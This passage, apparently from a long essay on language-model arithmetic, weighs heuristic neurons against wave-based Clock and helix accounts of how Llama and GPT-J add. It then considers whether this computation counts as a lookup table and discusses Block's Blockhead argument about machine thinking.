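Some heuristics don't match any of the measured waves, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to remainders after division by 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Unlike the periods, none of these numbers divides a power of 10. If such neurons are common in addition, the waves are an incomplete description of the computation. Naganna and colleagues counted remainder rules for addition but grouped them together, so their figures don't show how often each divisor occurs.

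Other neurons' outputs look more like waves than their labels suggest. One neuron in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B is labelled "6 in the tens place of the result", but the ten tokens it promotes most, which include 164, 363, 464 and 963, all end in 63 or 64. A plain rule about the tens digit would promote 160 and 169 as much as 164. A wave that repeats every 100 and peaks between 63 and 64 would favour these ten tokens.

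### What feeds a neuron that responds to the result

The translation shows that two descriptions of a neuron's response can agree, but it doesn't show how the network computes the information the neuron responds to. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 8 needs information about *a* + *b*, but the network has only *a* and *b* until some component combines them.

The sizes of two numbers are easy to combine. If each number's vector contains its position on a line, copying both values to the last token adds them, because everything written to the residual stream is summed. A neuron with a threshold can then fire for all sums above, say, 150. To stop at 180, the network needs a second threshold or a gate. In one of Llama's gated neurons, one input could grow as *s* − 150 and the other shrink as 180 − *s*, where *s* is the result. Their product is 8 × 22 = 176 when *s* is 158, and negative when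 *s* is above 180. Below 150, the gate is nearly closed. Nobody has shown that the neuron for results from 150 to 180 works this way, but a single neuron could, and the positions on the line wouldn't have to be very precise.

Remainders are harder to read from a line. The parity of a sum changes 198 times between 0 and 198, so reading it this way would take many thresholds, each accurate to less than one unit. GPT-J's line is far too imprecise for this. The network has to compute the sum's remainder from the remainders of the two operands instead. Those are available early, because the number vectors contain periodic codes and some first-layer neurons fire for numbers with a particular last digit.

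But a single threshold can't combine the two numbers' remainders, as Lindsey and colleagues' argument about pairs of digits shows. An earlier step has to either detect pairs of remainders and pool those with the same result, or multiply waves, as the Clock algorithm does. The first method takes 4 pairs for parity, 25 for remainders after division by 5 and 100 for last digits.

The best evidence about this step comes from Feucht and colleagues. They searched Llama-3.1-8B's vector at the last position of the prompt for a small set of directions that carries one quantity, such as the starting month, and nothing else. To test a set, they copied the vector's content along those directions from one prompt to another. If they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, which is two months after October.

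Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months in this way worked over 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer, using a set of directions for it, worked almost every time. So a single MLP layer turns two separate inputs into their sum. The result is less clear for ordinary addition, where swapping an input before that layer worked only about 60 per cent of the time.

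Naganna and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B and found that accuracy first passed 50 per cent at layer 19, whether the problem was in symbols, code or words. If Llama-3-8B adds at about the same depth as Llama-3.1-8B, 13 of the 16 layers in which Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons come after the sum is available, so neurons in those layers can respond to the sum without having computed it.

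The labels fit this. For addition in symbols, Naganna and colleagues counted these labels among the neurons that Llama-3-8B shares across all three forms:

| Kind of rule | About the result | About one operand |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern | 808 | 222 |
| Remainder | 596 | 17 |
| Range | 387 | 167 |

One neuron can have several labels of the same kind. Result labels outnumber operand labels most for remainders, by 35 to 1. If these neurons computed the sum's remainder from the operands, many more should respond to an operand's remainder. Result labels make up 79 per cent of the total in Llama-3-8B, but about 56 per cent in the model with one billion weights.

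### How the scoring favours results

Part of that lead may come from Nikankin and colleagues' labelling procedure. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the amount its output vector raises the correct answer's score, but only for rules about the result. That amount depends only on the result, so it is the same for 100 + 150 and 120 + 130.

A neuron could have nearly the same activation on every addition prompt while its output promotes numbers in the 250s. Multiplying its activation by how much it promotes each prompt's answer would rank prompts with answers in the 250s highest, so the neuron would get a label such as "result from 250 to 259". Silencing the neuron wouldn't expose the mistake, because this would mostly hurt performance on prompts with answers in the 250s, as expected if the label were right.

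The way Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons reduces this problem. They only labelled neurons for which swapping in the activation from another prompt changed the output, which excludes neurons with constant activation. Their maps also plot activation before any multiplication, and some show clear diagonal bands, so some neurons do respond to the result. But a neuron that responds weakly to one operand could still be selected and get a result label because of its output. Naganna and colleagues use the same scoring. Their comparison with shuffled labels can't rule out the problem, because it tests whether a neuron's labels stay the same across forms, and they would even if the scoring had produced them.

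The bias can add result labels but can't remove operand labels, because operand scoring skips the multiplication. The finding that operand remainders are rare is therefore more reliable than the finding that result rules are common.

The scoring also doesn't distinguish a sharp rule from a smooth wave, because it ignores how quickly a neuron's response falls off beyond its top prompts. If a neuron's support for the answer follows a wave with period 10 that peaks at results ending in 8, the neuron would get a perfect score for "ends in 8", although its support for results ending in 7 or 9 is 81 per cent as strong. Likewise, a neuron that follows a long wave peaking at 165 would get a perfect score for "150 to 180".

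Multiplying a neuron's activation by its output can change its apparent period. Suppose both follow a wave with period 10 around zero and peak at results ending in 8. At results ending in 3, both are at their most negative, so their product is as high as at the peak. The neuron would then score as following a rule for results that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. This could happen in Llama, where gated neurons can have negative activations.

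Researchers could therefore compile a list of heuristics even if the neurons' responses are waves. To find out whether the responses are waves, researchers would have to publish the shape of each neuron's response as well as its best-matching label.

### Heuristics as the last stage of a Clock

On one reading, the network adds with waves, and the heuristic neurons then turn the result into a token. The two studies of GPT-J fit together well on this reading. Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristic neurons from layer 17 onwards, and nine of those eleven layers are in the stage where, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model translates the sum into an answer.

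Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons there that fit both accounts. About 700 neurons account for 80 per cent of the direct effect on the answer's score, and 84 per cent of the neurons with the strongest direct effects come after layer 18. These neurons typically promote and suppress numbers at regular intervals. When a neuron's input depends mainly on one wave in *a* + *b*, its output often has the same period. A neuron that responds to sums with certain remainders on division by that period, and promotes numbers with the same remainders, is a remainder heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense.

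The last step of the Clock algorithm scores every candidate answer, and the small networks that add on a circle spread that work over many neurons that each predict the sum poorly. So an unordered sum of weak contributions in the last stage is not evidence that a model lacks an algorithm.

This reading has gaps. The step that multiplies the waves is missing in GPT-J. GPT-J's late neurons have periodic outputs, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say simple trigonometric functions don't fit them well. The reading also covers only addition and perhaps subtraction, since the helix did less well on multiplication and whole-number division. Heuristic neurons turned up for all four operations, and one multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, which doesn't obviously fit the helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

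### Waves as a summary of many separate rules

Someone who doubts the Clock can argue that narrow rules would produce the same waves. Rules about last digits, parity or size are sums of waves, so if thousands of neurons each follow such a rule, their combined output will contain waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and more. A Fourier analysis would find these waves even if no component computes with angles. Fu and colleagues found peaks at these periods even in a count of how often numbers occur in text, which gives this view some support.

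Feucht and colleagues' steering experiments are also consistent with it. The researchers had to enlarge the waves greatly, and the results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". If the later layers used only the waves, the starting prompt and the size of the waves should not matter so much.

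One finding about the operands is hard to reconcile with the view that the waves merely summarize many separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle with period 100 to GPT-J's vectors for all numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, then checked where the vectors for 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. They landed close to their expected positions on the circle, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example. If the model had only separate rules for separate numbers, there would be no reason to expect this. However, the result shows how GPT-J stores numbers, not how it adds them.

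At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons do much of the addition. Each responds with one period and writes to the pair of directions for that period. Groups of neurons with different periods write to directions that are almost perfectly at right angles to each other. A neuron with a sharp rule for "ends in 8" should instead write equally strongly at periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5. The model therefore seems to use the waves as its units of computation at this layer.

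### A mixture of methods

A model might also use waves for part of an addition and narrower rules for the rest. Parity is a small example. In the Clock algorithm, odd plus odd and even plus even are the same case, since both bring the period-2 dial back to its starting point. Of the two parity neurons at layer 18, one responds only when both numbers are even and the other when an even number is added to an odd one; neither is dedicated to odd plus odd. When Feucht and colleagues set both neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. So these neurons write to a wave, but a narrow rule about the combination of operands triggers them.

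Some neurons with period 5 respond to a pair of remainders, one from the starting hour and one from the number of hours. Each acts like an entry in a table of pairs, and their outputs add up to a position on a dial, so it seems pointless to ask whether such a neuron belongs to the bag of heuristics or to the Clock.

The removal experiments also suggest that other parts of the model contribute to addition besides the 28 neurons. Without these neurons, Llama-3.1-8B still gets 24 per cent of additions right, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. With only these neurons working at layer 18, most of the extra errors occur when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. Neurons that respond to the size of the numbers, but not periodically, would explain the errors equally well.

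The approximate size of an answer and its exact value can also emerge at different layers. Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B on larger sums and found that the numbers favoured after attention were close to the right size at layer 28, well before the exact answer appeared. This would be consistent with a model that combines a rough estimate with separate work on remainders, but the logit lens can't show whether the model uses different methods for the two.

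The evidence on addition so far most plausibly points to a mixture of heuristics and a general algorithm. In the late layers, heuristic neurons probably act mostly on a sum the model has already computed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the step that produces the sum works with waves, but at least some of its neurons respond to particular combinations of remainders. In GPT-J, this step is still unknown. A mixed account can fit almost any result unless it predicts which neurons depend on waves.

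### Experiments that would separate the readings

The most direct test would be to change one wave and measure how the heuristic neurons respond. Just after the layer that adds, a researcher could rotate the wave with period 10 by 36 degrees, or one digit, without changing its size or anything else. If late neurons get the answer from that wave, those that normally fire for sums ending in 8 should now fire for sums ending in 7, and a rotation of 18 degrees should produce something in between. If they get their information from the operands by other routes, their firing should not change. If the model uses both, only some neurons would change, and the experiment would identify which.

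Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test, but they reset several periods at once and recorded only the model's output. For ordinary addition, they used numbers up to 10 and targets up to 23. They also reversed the sign of all 28 neurons, which turns every dial by half a circle. Accuracy on addition fell to 3 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when the neurons were switched off. This fits the wave account, because the reversed neurons would point to a wrong answer. But reversing a narrow rule would also make it count against the right answer, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

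A complementary experiment would erase the separate codes for *a* and *b* after layer 18 and keep the code for their sum. Neurons in later layers that only read out the sum should be unaffected, while those that apply rules directly to *a* and *b* should fail.

Tests on unseen pairs of numbers need careful design to distinguish waves from rules. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model got nearly all held-out sums right, which rules out a table with one entry per pair. But either waves or rules could produce this result, because both apply to many pairs. With numbers up to 260, every combination of last digits would still have occurred hundreds of times in training, so the model could have learned rules for last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark held out numbers when they fitted the helix, but those numbers had appeared in the model's training text.

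A better test would be to train a model on text and exercises that include no sums with a 6 and a 9 in the units. A model that detects pairs of digits would have no detector for 6 and 9, so it should get the last digit of 36 + 59 wrong, while a model that multiplies waves should get it right because it has learned the positions of 6 and 9 from other sums. Researchers would also have to run the test on small networks that add on a circle for comparison, because Gu and colleagues report that even these can fail on pairs too far from any in their training data.

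Researchers could run two checks without any new training. The first is to score result rules on activations alone and count how many of the 808 and 596 labels remain. The second is to look for a wave with period 10/3 in the contributions of the neurons labelled with last digits. This wave would be as strong as the one with period 10 if the neurons follow sharp rules, and weak or absent if they respond smoothly.

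## What each finding implies for calling the computation a lookup table

A sceptic can say that a language model is only looking things up when it adds, whatever mixture of waves and rules it uses. The waves and rules are stored in weights that don't change after training, and every forward pass reads from those weights. How strong this objection is depends on what "lookup table" means, because people can use the phrase to make much weaker or stronger claims.

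The boldest claim is that the model has a problem table, with one finished answer per problem.

A more modest claim is that the model has tables for parts of a problem, such as the last digits of the two numbers, and combines the results.

"It is a lookup table" can also just mean that somebody could write out the model's behaviour as a table. For additions with operands from 0 to 300, this table would have 301 × 301 = 90,601 rows. A calculator or a careful pupil who adds in columns would produce the same rows. Every function with finitely many inputs has such a table, so calling the model a lookup table in this sense doesn't distinguish its method from any other. Only claims about problem tables and part tables are worth testing.

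### Counting entries and neurons

School addition uses a part table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and a rule for carrying. For 226 + 68, a pupil remembers that 6 + 8 is 14, writes 4, and carries 1. The pupil then remembers that 2 + 6 is 8, adds the carried 1 to get 9, and copies the 2, which gives 294. The entry for 6 + 8 supplies the last digit of 900 of the 90,601 additions.

The two kinds of table grow very differently:

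| Largest operand | Entries in a problem table | Entries in the digit table |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90,601 | 100 |
| 999 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 999,999 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 100 |

Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, or one for every 28 problems. That ratio doesn't rule out a lookup table, because a network can spread an answer over many weights and doesn't need a separate neuron for each one. Each of these neurons has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so together they have about 39 million weights. Each of the 90,601 answers is one of 601 possible sums, so storing them all would take about 840,000 bits, or one bit for every 47 weights.

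The transformer that adds modulo 113 used the same 512 neurons first to memorize its training pairs and later to run the Clock algorithm, so you couldn't tell from the number of neurons which method it was using.

A larger network may be more likely to memorize, though it doesn't have to. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), smaller transformers tended to learn the structure of a task, while larger ones trained on the same task quickly memorized the training data.

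The number of problems each neuron helps with is more informative. The neuron in Llama-3-8B that supports answers in the 250s is relevant to 2,555 additions. Another, which responds when the first operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, is relevant to 18,060.

### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish a problem table from other methods. Does the model answer problems it has never seen? Does one component contribute to many problems? Do later steps use intermediate results? Do the errors follow the structure of a method, or occur wherever an entry is missing?

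| Test | Problem table | School addition | Clock network | Heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unseen problems | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| One component serves many problems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later steps use intermediate results | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Errors follow the method | No | Yes | Expected, but it makes almost none | Mostly |

The Clock network gives the best evidence on unseen problems, because Nanda and colleagues knew exactly which pairs it had trained on. It correctly answered nearly all of the roughly 8,900 other pairs. About 30 per cent of those were training pairs in reverse order, which a lookup table that ignored order could also answer, but some 6,300 were not in the training data in either order.

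The evidence for Llama-3-8B is indirect because Meta hasn't published the model's training text, so nobody outside the company can check which of the 90,601 sums it contains. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL answered nearly all of the sums they held out of fine-tuning, but some of those may have occurred in its original training text. The OLMo 2 models' training text is public, so researchers could run a better test by finding sums that never occur in it and checking whether the models get them right.

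Success on unseen problems rules out a table of memorized problems, but it doesn't prove that a model has a general method. One model in *Too Big to Think* solved single-digit problems it hadn't seen, such as 5 + 7 and 7 − 5, without mistakes. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the operands went up to 19. The paper calls this narrow extrapolation within the training domain.

Components shared across problems are easy to find in both cases. Each frequency in the Clock network affects the scores for all 12,769 pairs. Llama's heuristic neurons each serve hundreds or thousands of problems, and many of these neurons serve problems written in symbols, code and words. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its feature for a final 6 and a final 9 across problems, as a pupil reuses an entry in a digit table.

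The Clock network clearly produces an intermediate result, the position of the sum on each dial, before it scores any answer. In Llama-3-8B, neurons in the first layer add facts about single numbers, and later neurons use them. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, one layer produces the sum and later layers turn it into a token. The verdict for the heuristic neurons is only "partly" because many of them add directly to the final answer scores, and no later step uses their output.

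A problem table with missing entries should fail on problems whose only common feature is their absence from the training text. Errors in language models usually have more structure. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B have trouble with the first digit of a three-digit sum when the tens digits add to 9, because a carry from the units would then change that first digit. Text has no reason to contain 147 + 255 less often than 147 + 293, so missing entries wouldn't explain this. Errors can also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse, who found in 2024 that a leading model's errors followed systematic patterns that changed with the tokenization.

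GPT-J's errors are hard to explain even with a looser problem table, one that returns the answer to a similar problem when it has no entry for the one asked. Without an entry for 226 − 68, such a table might return the answer to 226 − 58, which is off by exactly 10, like most of GPT-J's errors. But 226 − 67 is at least as similar, and its answer is off by only 1. To match GPT-J, the table would have to mix up tens much more often than units, which makes sense if the model handles the digits separately but not if it stores whole problems.

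School addition passes all four tests even though it relies on a memorized table. Passing the tests is therefore evidence only against problem tables, and a model that passes them may still use part tables.

### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers in text

In one respect, older models' errors did look like gaps in a lookup table. GPT-3's developers argued in 2020 that it couldn't be recalling its answers to sums, because those exact sums hardly ever appeared in its training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) replied that accuracy could be predicted from a much simpler statistic, the frequency of the numbers themselves.

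They studied GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. They asked each model to multiply or add 100 common first operands and every number from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first operand appeared in the Pile. Their performance gap is the difference in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths:

$$\Delta=\text{Acc}(\text{top }10\%)-\text{Acc}(\text{bottom }10\%)$$

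They also calculated the gap from how often two of the numbers in a problem occurred within five words of each other. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J's results were:

| | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

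GPT-J was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on both. Even the "rare" numbers in the study occurred millions of times, so the model had plenty of chances to learn them.

These gaps are large but weak evidence for a problem table, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 with almost any method. Razeghi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) separates size from frequency on a different task, counting the items in a list. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number was than with how large it was, so frequency probably has some effect of its own, at least on counting.

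If a model looked up answers in a table of number pairs, its accuracy should depend on how often the two operands occur together. But counting both operands instead of only the first widened the accuracy gap between common and rare terms by just 1.7 points for multiplication and 4.9 for addition, so most of the gap appears when counting one number alone. Counting how often the first operand occurs with the answer gives a gap that fits memorization better, especially for multiplication, though small answers are both more common and easier, which could also explain it.

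Frequency could affect accuracy without any stored answers if models represent rare numbers less accurately. An algorithm that reads a noisy vector can give a wrong answer even if every later step is correct. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, argues that rare numbers get noisier vectors because models see fewer examples of them, and it lists the uneven frequency of numbers in training text among the causes of weak arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues' experiment with a small Llama model supports this explanation, since adjusting the vectors of four badly represented numbers reduced the errors on sums that contained them.

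GPT-J also has number helices and heuristic neurons, so a single model can use structured number codes and still do better on common numbers.

A sharper test would compare problems built from the same numbers. The problem 24 × 7 should be common in text because it gives the number of hours in a week. If a model has memorized the answer, it should be more accurate on 24 × 7 and 23 × 6 together than on 24 × 6 and 23 × 7 together. Both pairs use the same four numbers, so the frequency of single numbers can't explain a difference. Researchers would need many such comparisons to balance out differences in difficulty.

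*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, repeated the experiment at different model sizes and stages of training. Accuracy was linked to frequency only in the larger models, and in multiplication the gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on. This looks like growing reliance on memory, but it could also be because weaker models get too few answers right to show a gap. Models with fewer than a billion weights got almost everything wrong.

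High overall accuracy also limits the gap in accuracy between problems with common numbers and those with rare ones. Llama-3-8B correctly answers 97 per cent of additions with operands up to 300. Even if all its errors fell on the tenth of problems with the rarest numbers, it would still solve 70 per cent of those, so the gap by that measure could be at most about 30 points. The gaps of almost 80 points that Razeghi and colleagues found were for multiplication in a model from 2021, so they don't show how much today's models depend on memory.

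### Removing the weights that memorized text depends on

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the weights that a model uses to recite its training text and checked which other abilities it lost.

They split the MLP weights of OLMo 2 7B into components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They then estimated the curvature of each component, which is roughly how sharply the model's predictions get worse when the component changes:

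$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Here μ is the average squared input along the direction the component reads from, and λ is the average squared gradient along the direction it writes to, both measured over about 20 million tokens of text. If the squared input is 1 on every token, μ is 1. If it is 1 on only one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, μ is 0.0001. Components used in many texts therefore have higher curvature than those used in only a few.

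Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components from three late layers. The model had been able to recite 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages exactly, and this fell to 3.4 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
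| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as before, including "20 + 80 + 160", but then gave 220 instead of 260.

Performance fell more on arithmetic than on factual recall, which fits stored answers but doesn't prove them. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the arithmetic problems, or that it may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They add that their results don't rule out a delicate structure like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

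The method can't easily separate these explanations, because it measures how rarely the model uses a component, not what the component does. Most text contains no sums, so even a circuit that added any two numbers perfectly would be idle on most tokens. Its curvature could therefore be low, and the edit might remove it along with the memorized passages. And even if the model had memorized common sums, they might survive the edit better than the passages did, because common facts survived much better than rare ones.

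Evidence from the training text suggests that models don't retrieve stored answers, at least for problems with several steps. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens most influenced the outputs of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they mostly differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the answers to intermediate steps. A document that influenced one problem often had a similar influence on others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, using a formula or code.

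This finding supports the idea that models learn procedures from text, but it is weaker evidence about how a model does a single step such as 6 + 9, which it could still have memorized.

### How table-like a heuristic neuron is

The case for calling parts of the computation lookup tables is strongest for the heuristic neurons. Training fixes both the pattern a neuron responds to (the key) and the numbers it promotes (the value). The neuron for the 250s promotes the same numbers whether the problem is 100 + 154 or 127 + 127.

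Some neurons come close to supplying a whole answer. One in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B fires when a subtraction has two identical operands, and it promotes 0 more than any other number. This pairing of pattern and answer covers 301 subtractions, from 0 − 0 to 300 − 300. It is hard to distinguish from a lookup, because no other neuron is needed to narrow the answer down.

A determined sceptic could extend the argument to the whole collection. Each problem activates certain neurons to certain degrees, and the answer depends only on this pattern. We could treat each pattern as an address and the answer as the entry stored there. The 3,200 neurons would then amount to a problem table after all, with 90,601 addresses.

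But the model stores nothing at those addresses. It computes 226 − 68 by adding up the effects of many neurons, none of which needs to store 158 as the answer to that problem. Combining effects this way requires fewer rules. With ten rules for each of the hundreds, tens and units digits, 30 rules can together pick out any one of 1,000 numbers, although each rule promotes 100 of them.

The entries in a bag of heuristics also aren't independent. In a table of problems and answers, someone can change the answer to 226 − 68 to 999 without affecting any other answer. Making the same change by editing the heuristics would mean altering neurons that the model uses for thousands of other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", which is accurate if memorization means storing answers to whole problems, but the model has still memorized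 the rules.

The last stage of the computation can look like a lookup table, but the model has to calculate which entries to use. For example, the key of a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out from the operands. A pupil using an addition table, by contrast, can find the entry for 6 + 8 by looking at the two digits on the page.

So the heuristic neurons are best described as partial tables with partly calculated keys, whose outputs the model adds. Adding outputs is a less powerful way to combine entries than carrying, which passes information from one lookup to the next and so lets a pupil use the same 100 entries on numbers of any length. A rule for results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results from 1,150 to 1,180, so the model would need more such rules to cover a wider range.

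### The stored sines of the Clock

The Clock algorithm also depends on stored values, because the modular network doesn't calculate cosines. The embedding matrix stores ten useful values for each of the 113 input numbers, or 1,130 in total, and the output weights store another 1,130 for the candidate answers. If retrieving stored values is enough to make something a lookup table, the Clock uses one in its first step and another in its last.

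People used to multiply in a similar way, using tables of logarithms. To multiply 2 by 3, you look up their logarithms, 0.3010 and 0.4771, and add them to get 0.7781. The closest logarithm in the table is 0.7782, which is the logarithm of 6. The procedure starts and ends with a lookup, but the table has no entry for 2 × 3, so the answer depends on the addition in between.

Between looking up the inputs and producing the answer, the Clock algorithm multiplies waves in one number by waves in the other. The network therefore has partial lookup tables, one for single inputs and one for single answers, but no entries for pairs of inputs.

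The Clock also only works if its stored values for all 113 numbers lie on circles in the correct order. Changing the values for 100 would affect all 225 pairs that contain it. Entries in a problem table don't have to fit together this way, so a table modulo 113 could hold 12,769 random answers as easily as the right ones.

This fit between the values also saves storage. Doubling the modulus doubles the number of rows the Clock needs but quadruples the number of input pairs. According to McCracken and colleagues, the number of frequencies per row needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus.

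Still, like a table of logarithms, the Clock can only handle numbers it has rows for. A network that read numbers one digit at a time would need only ten rows, one for each digit, but it would also need a way to carry.

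## Whether a collection of heuristics counts as thinking

Llama-3-8B probably doesn't store a separate answer for each sum, so it isn't a Blockhead for arithmetic. But a pocket calculator isn't a Blockhead either, so this alone doesn't make the model a thinker.

A machine does arithmetic if it gets sums right, over some range, because of how it processes the numbers. Llama-3-8B does arithmetic in this sense. Understanding arithmetic also requires grasping how facts about numbers fit together. Someone who understands subtraction, for example, knows that 226 − 68 must be 158 if 158 + 68 is 226. The claim that a machine thinks is about the whole system. Block uses the word "intelligent" this way, for anything that has thought or reason at all, rather than to compare people's cleverness.

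### What Block's argument rests on

Block attacks a definition on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might type. He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, may not reply sensibly and is still intelligent. One counterexample is enough to refute the definition:

1. If the definition is right, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
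2. Blockhead is logically possible and would have the capacity.
3. Blockhead isn't intelligent.
4. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject step 3. Block defends that step with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other. Jones's moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence of his own intelligence. Blockhead's replies also come from other people. If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

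Block considers Blockhead unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", although the story suggests the reason is that other people did its thinking. In a footnote, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it. The programmers' work only explains how such simple processing can look clever. Block also denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

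Block also does not require a thinker to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade, write and joke with us, but whose minds work differently from ours. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for this. He claims only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He says Blockhead lacks "richness", which he guesses has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, though he wishes he could be more specific.

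### Whether the argument reaches partial rules

Block did consider machines that work by tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranks "father" above "everybody" and prints one of its stock questions about fathers. Block calls the program "totally without intelligence". He also suggests that a hybrid, with a fairly small store of conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well in a Turing test as most people. He thinks the tricks would save memory without making the machine smarter.

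The bag of heuristics that Llama-3-8B uses for subtraction differs from ELIZA in two ways. First, ELIZA picks one rule, which prints a reply that Weizenbaum wrote, sometimes with the user's words inserted, while Llama-3-8B combines many rules, and for most problems none of them contains the answer. Second, the model's rules developed during training rather than being written by a person.

When a model answers a sum that nobody ever wrote down, it can't be repeating someone else's answer. It learned from other people's sums, as every pupil does. A sceptic might reply that the people who wrote the training text are the model's programmers, and that the model echoes them as Jones echoes the grandmasters. That objection is fair when the model recites a passage word for word.

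It is harder to say whether Block's deeper complaint, that the processing is too elementary, applies to the heuristics. Each neuron in the model does very little, but so does a single nerve cell, so the comparison has to be between whole mechanisms. Llama-3-8B clearly does more than Blockhead, which finds a matching string and prints the next line. The model brings two numbers together, uses facts about each, and combines thousands of partial rules, each of which serves many problems. But during one forward pass, it doesn't obviously apply any abstract principle of problem solving, and its weights don't change.

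Block also imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It applies general laws, needs no store of replies and behaves exactly as you do. He argues that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating how particles move, not doing philosophy. He admits that he only sketches an argument for this, and many people will find the case less clear than Blockhead. If he is right, neither general laws nor a huge amount of computation is enough for the richness he has in mind.

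In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing a more exact condition. He held that an intelligent system must reply sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion, in which each step added to a task multiplies the resources needed. A bag of heuristics does fairly well by this standard. Handling longer numbers means adding far fewer rules than the entries a table of problems would need, although the model would still need some way to work out each new digit.

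Block replies that Dennett's condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted psychologism. He also argues that the condition is ambiguous. If it means that a system must avoid combinatorial explosion altogether, people may fail it, because human methods may only postpone the explosion. If postponing it is enough, a compressed version of Blockhead might pass. Sharing rules between problems is an improvement on storing answers, but it doesn't by itself make a system intelligent.

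Block's argument therefore leaves open whether a system built from partial rules can think, because it excludes one kind of processing but establishes little about what would be enough for thought.

### Why an algorithm is not enough

A pocket calculator adds any two numbers that fit on its display, using a procedure that works every time, yet hardly anyone believes that it thinks. It is a counterexample to the simple view that a machine thinks about sums if it uses a general algorithm and only imitates thinking if it uses heuristics.

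The small transformer that adds modulo 113 learned the Clock algorithm in training, without anyone programming it in. A defender of the simple answer could say that a calculator's algorithm belongs to its engineers, as Blockhead's puns belong to its programmers, but could not say the same of this transformer. Yet it performs only one operation, on 113 numbers. If learning and running a general algorithm is enough for thinking, then thinking is a much smaller achievement than most people suppose.

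Some philosophers would accept that result and say that thinking comes in very small degrees. On that view, learning the Clock algorithm would give the small transformer only a tiny amount of thought, and the interesting question would be what else a system needs before it thinks as people do. A longer display lets a calculator handle larger numbers but doesn't bring it any closer to thinking that way.

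### How people add

People use many methods to do sums, so saying that a system can't be thinking if it lacks a general algorithm for them could rule out people too.

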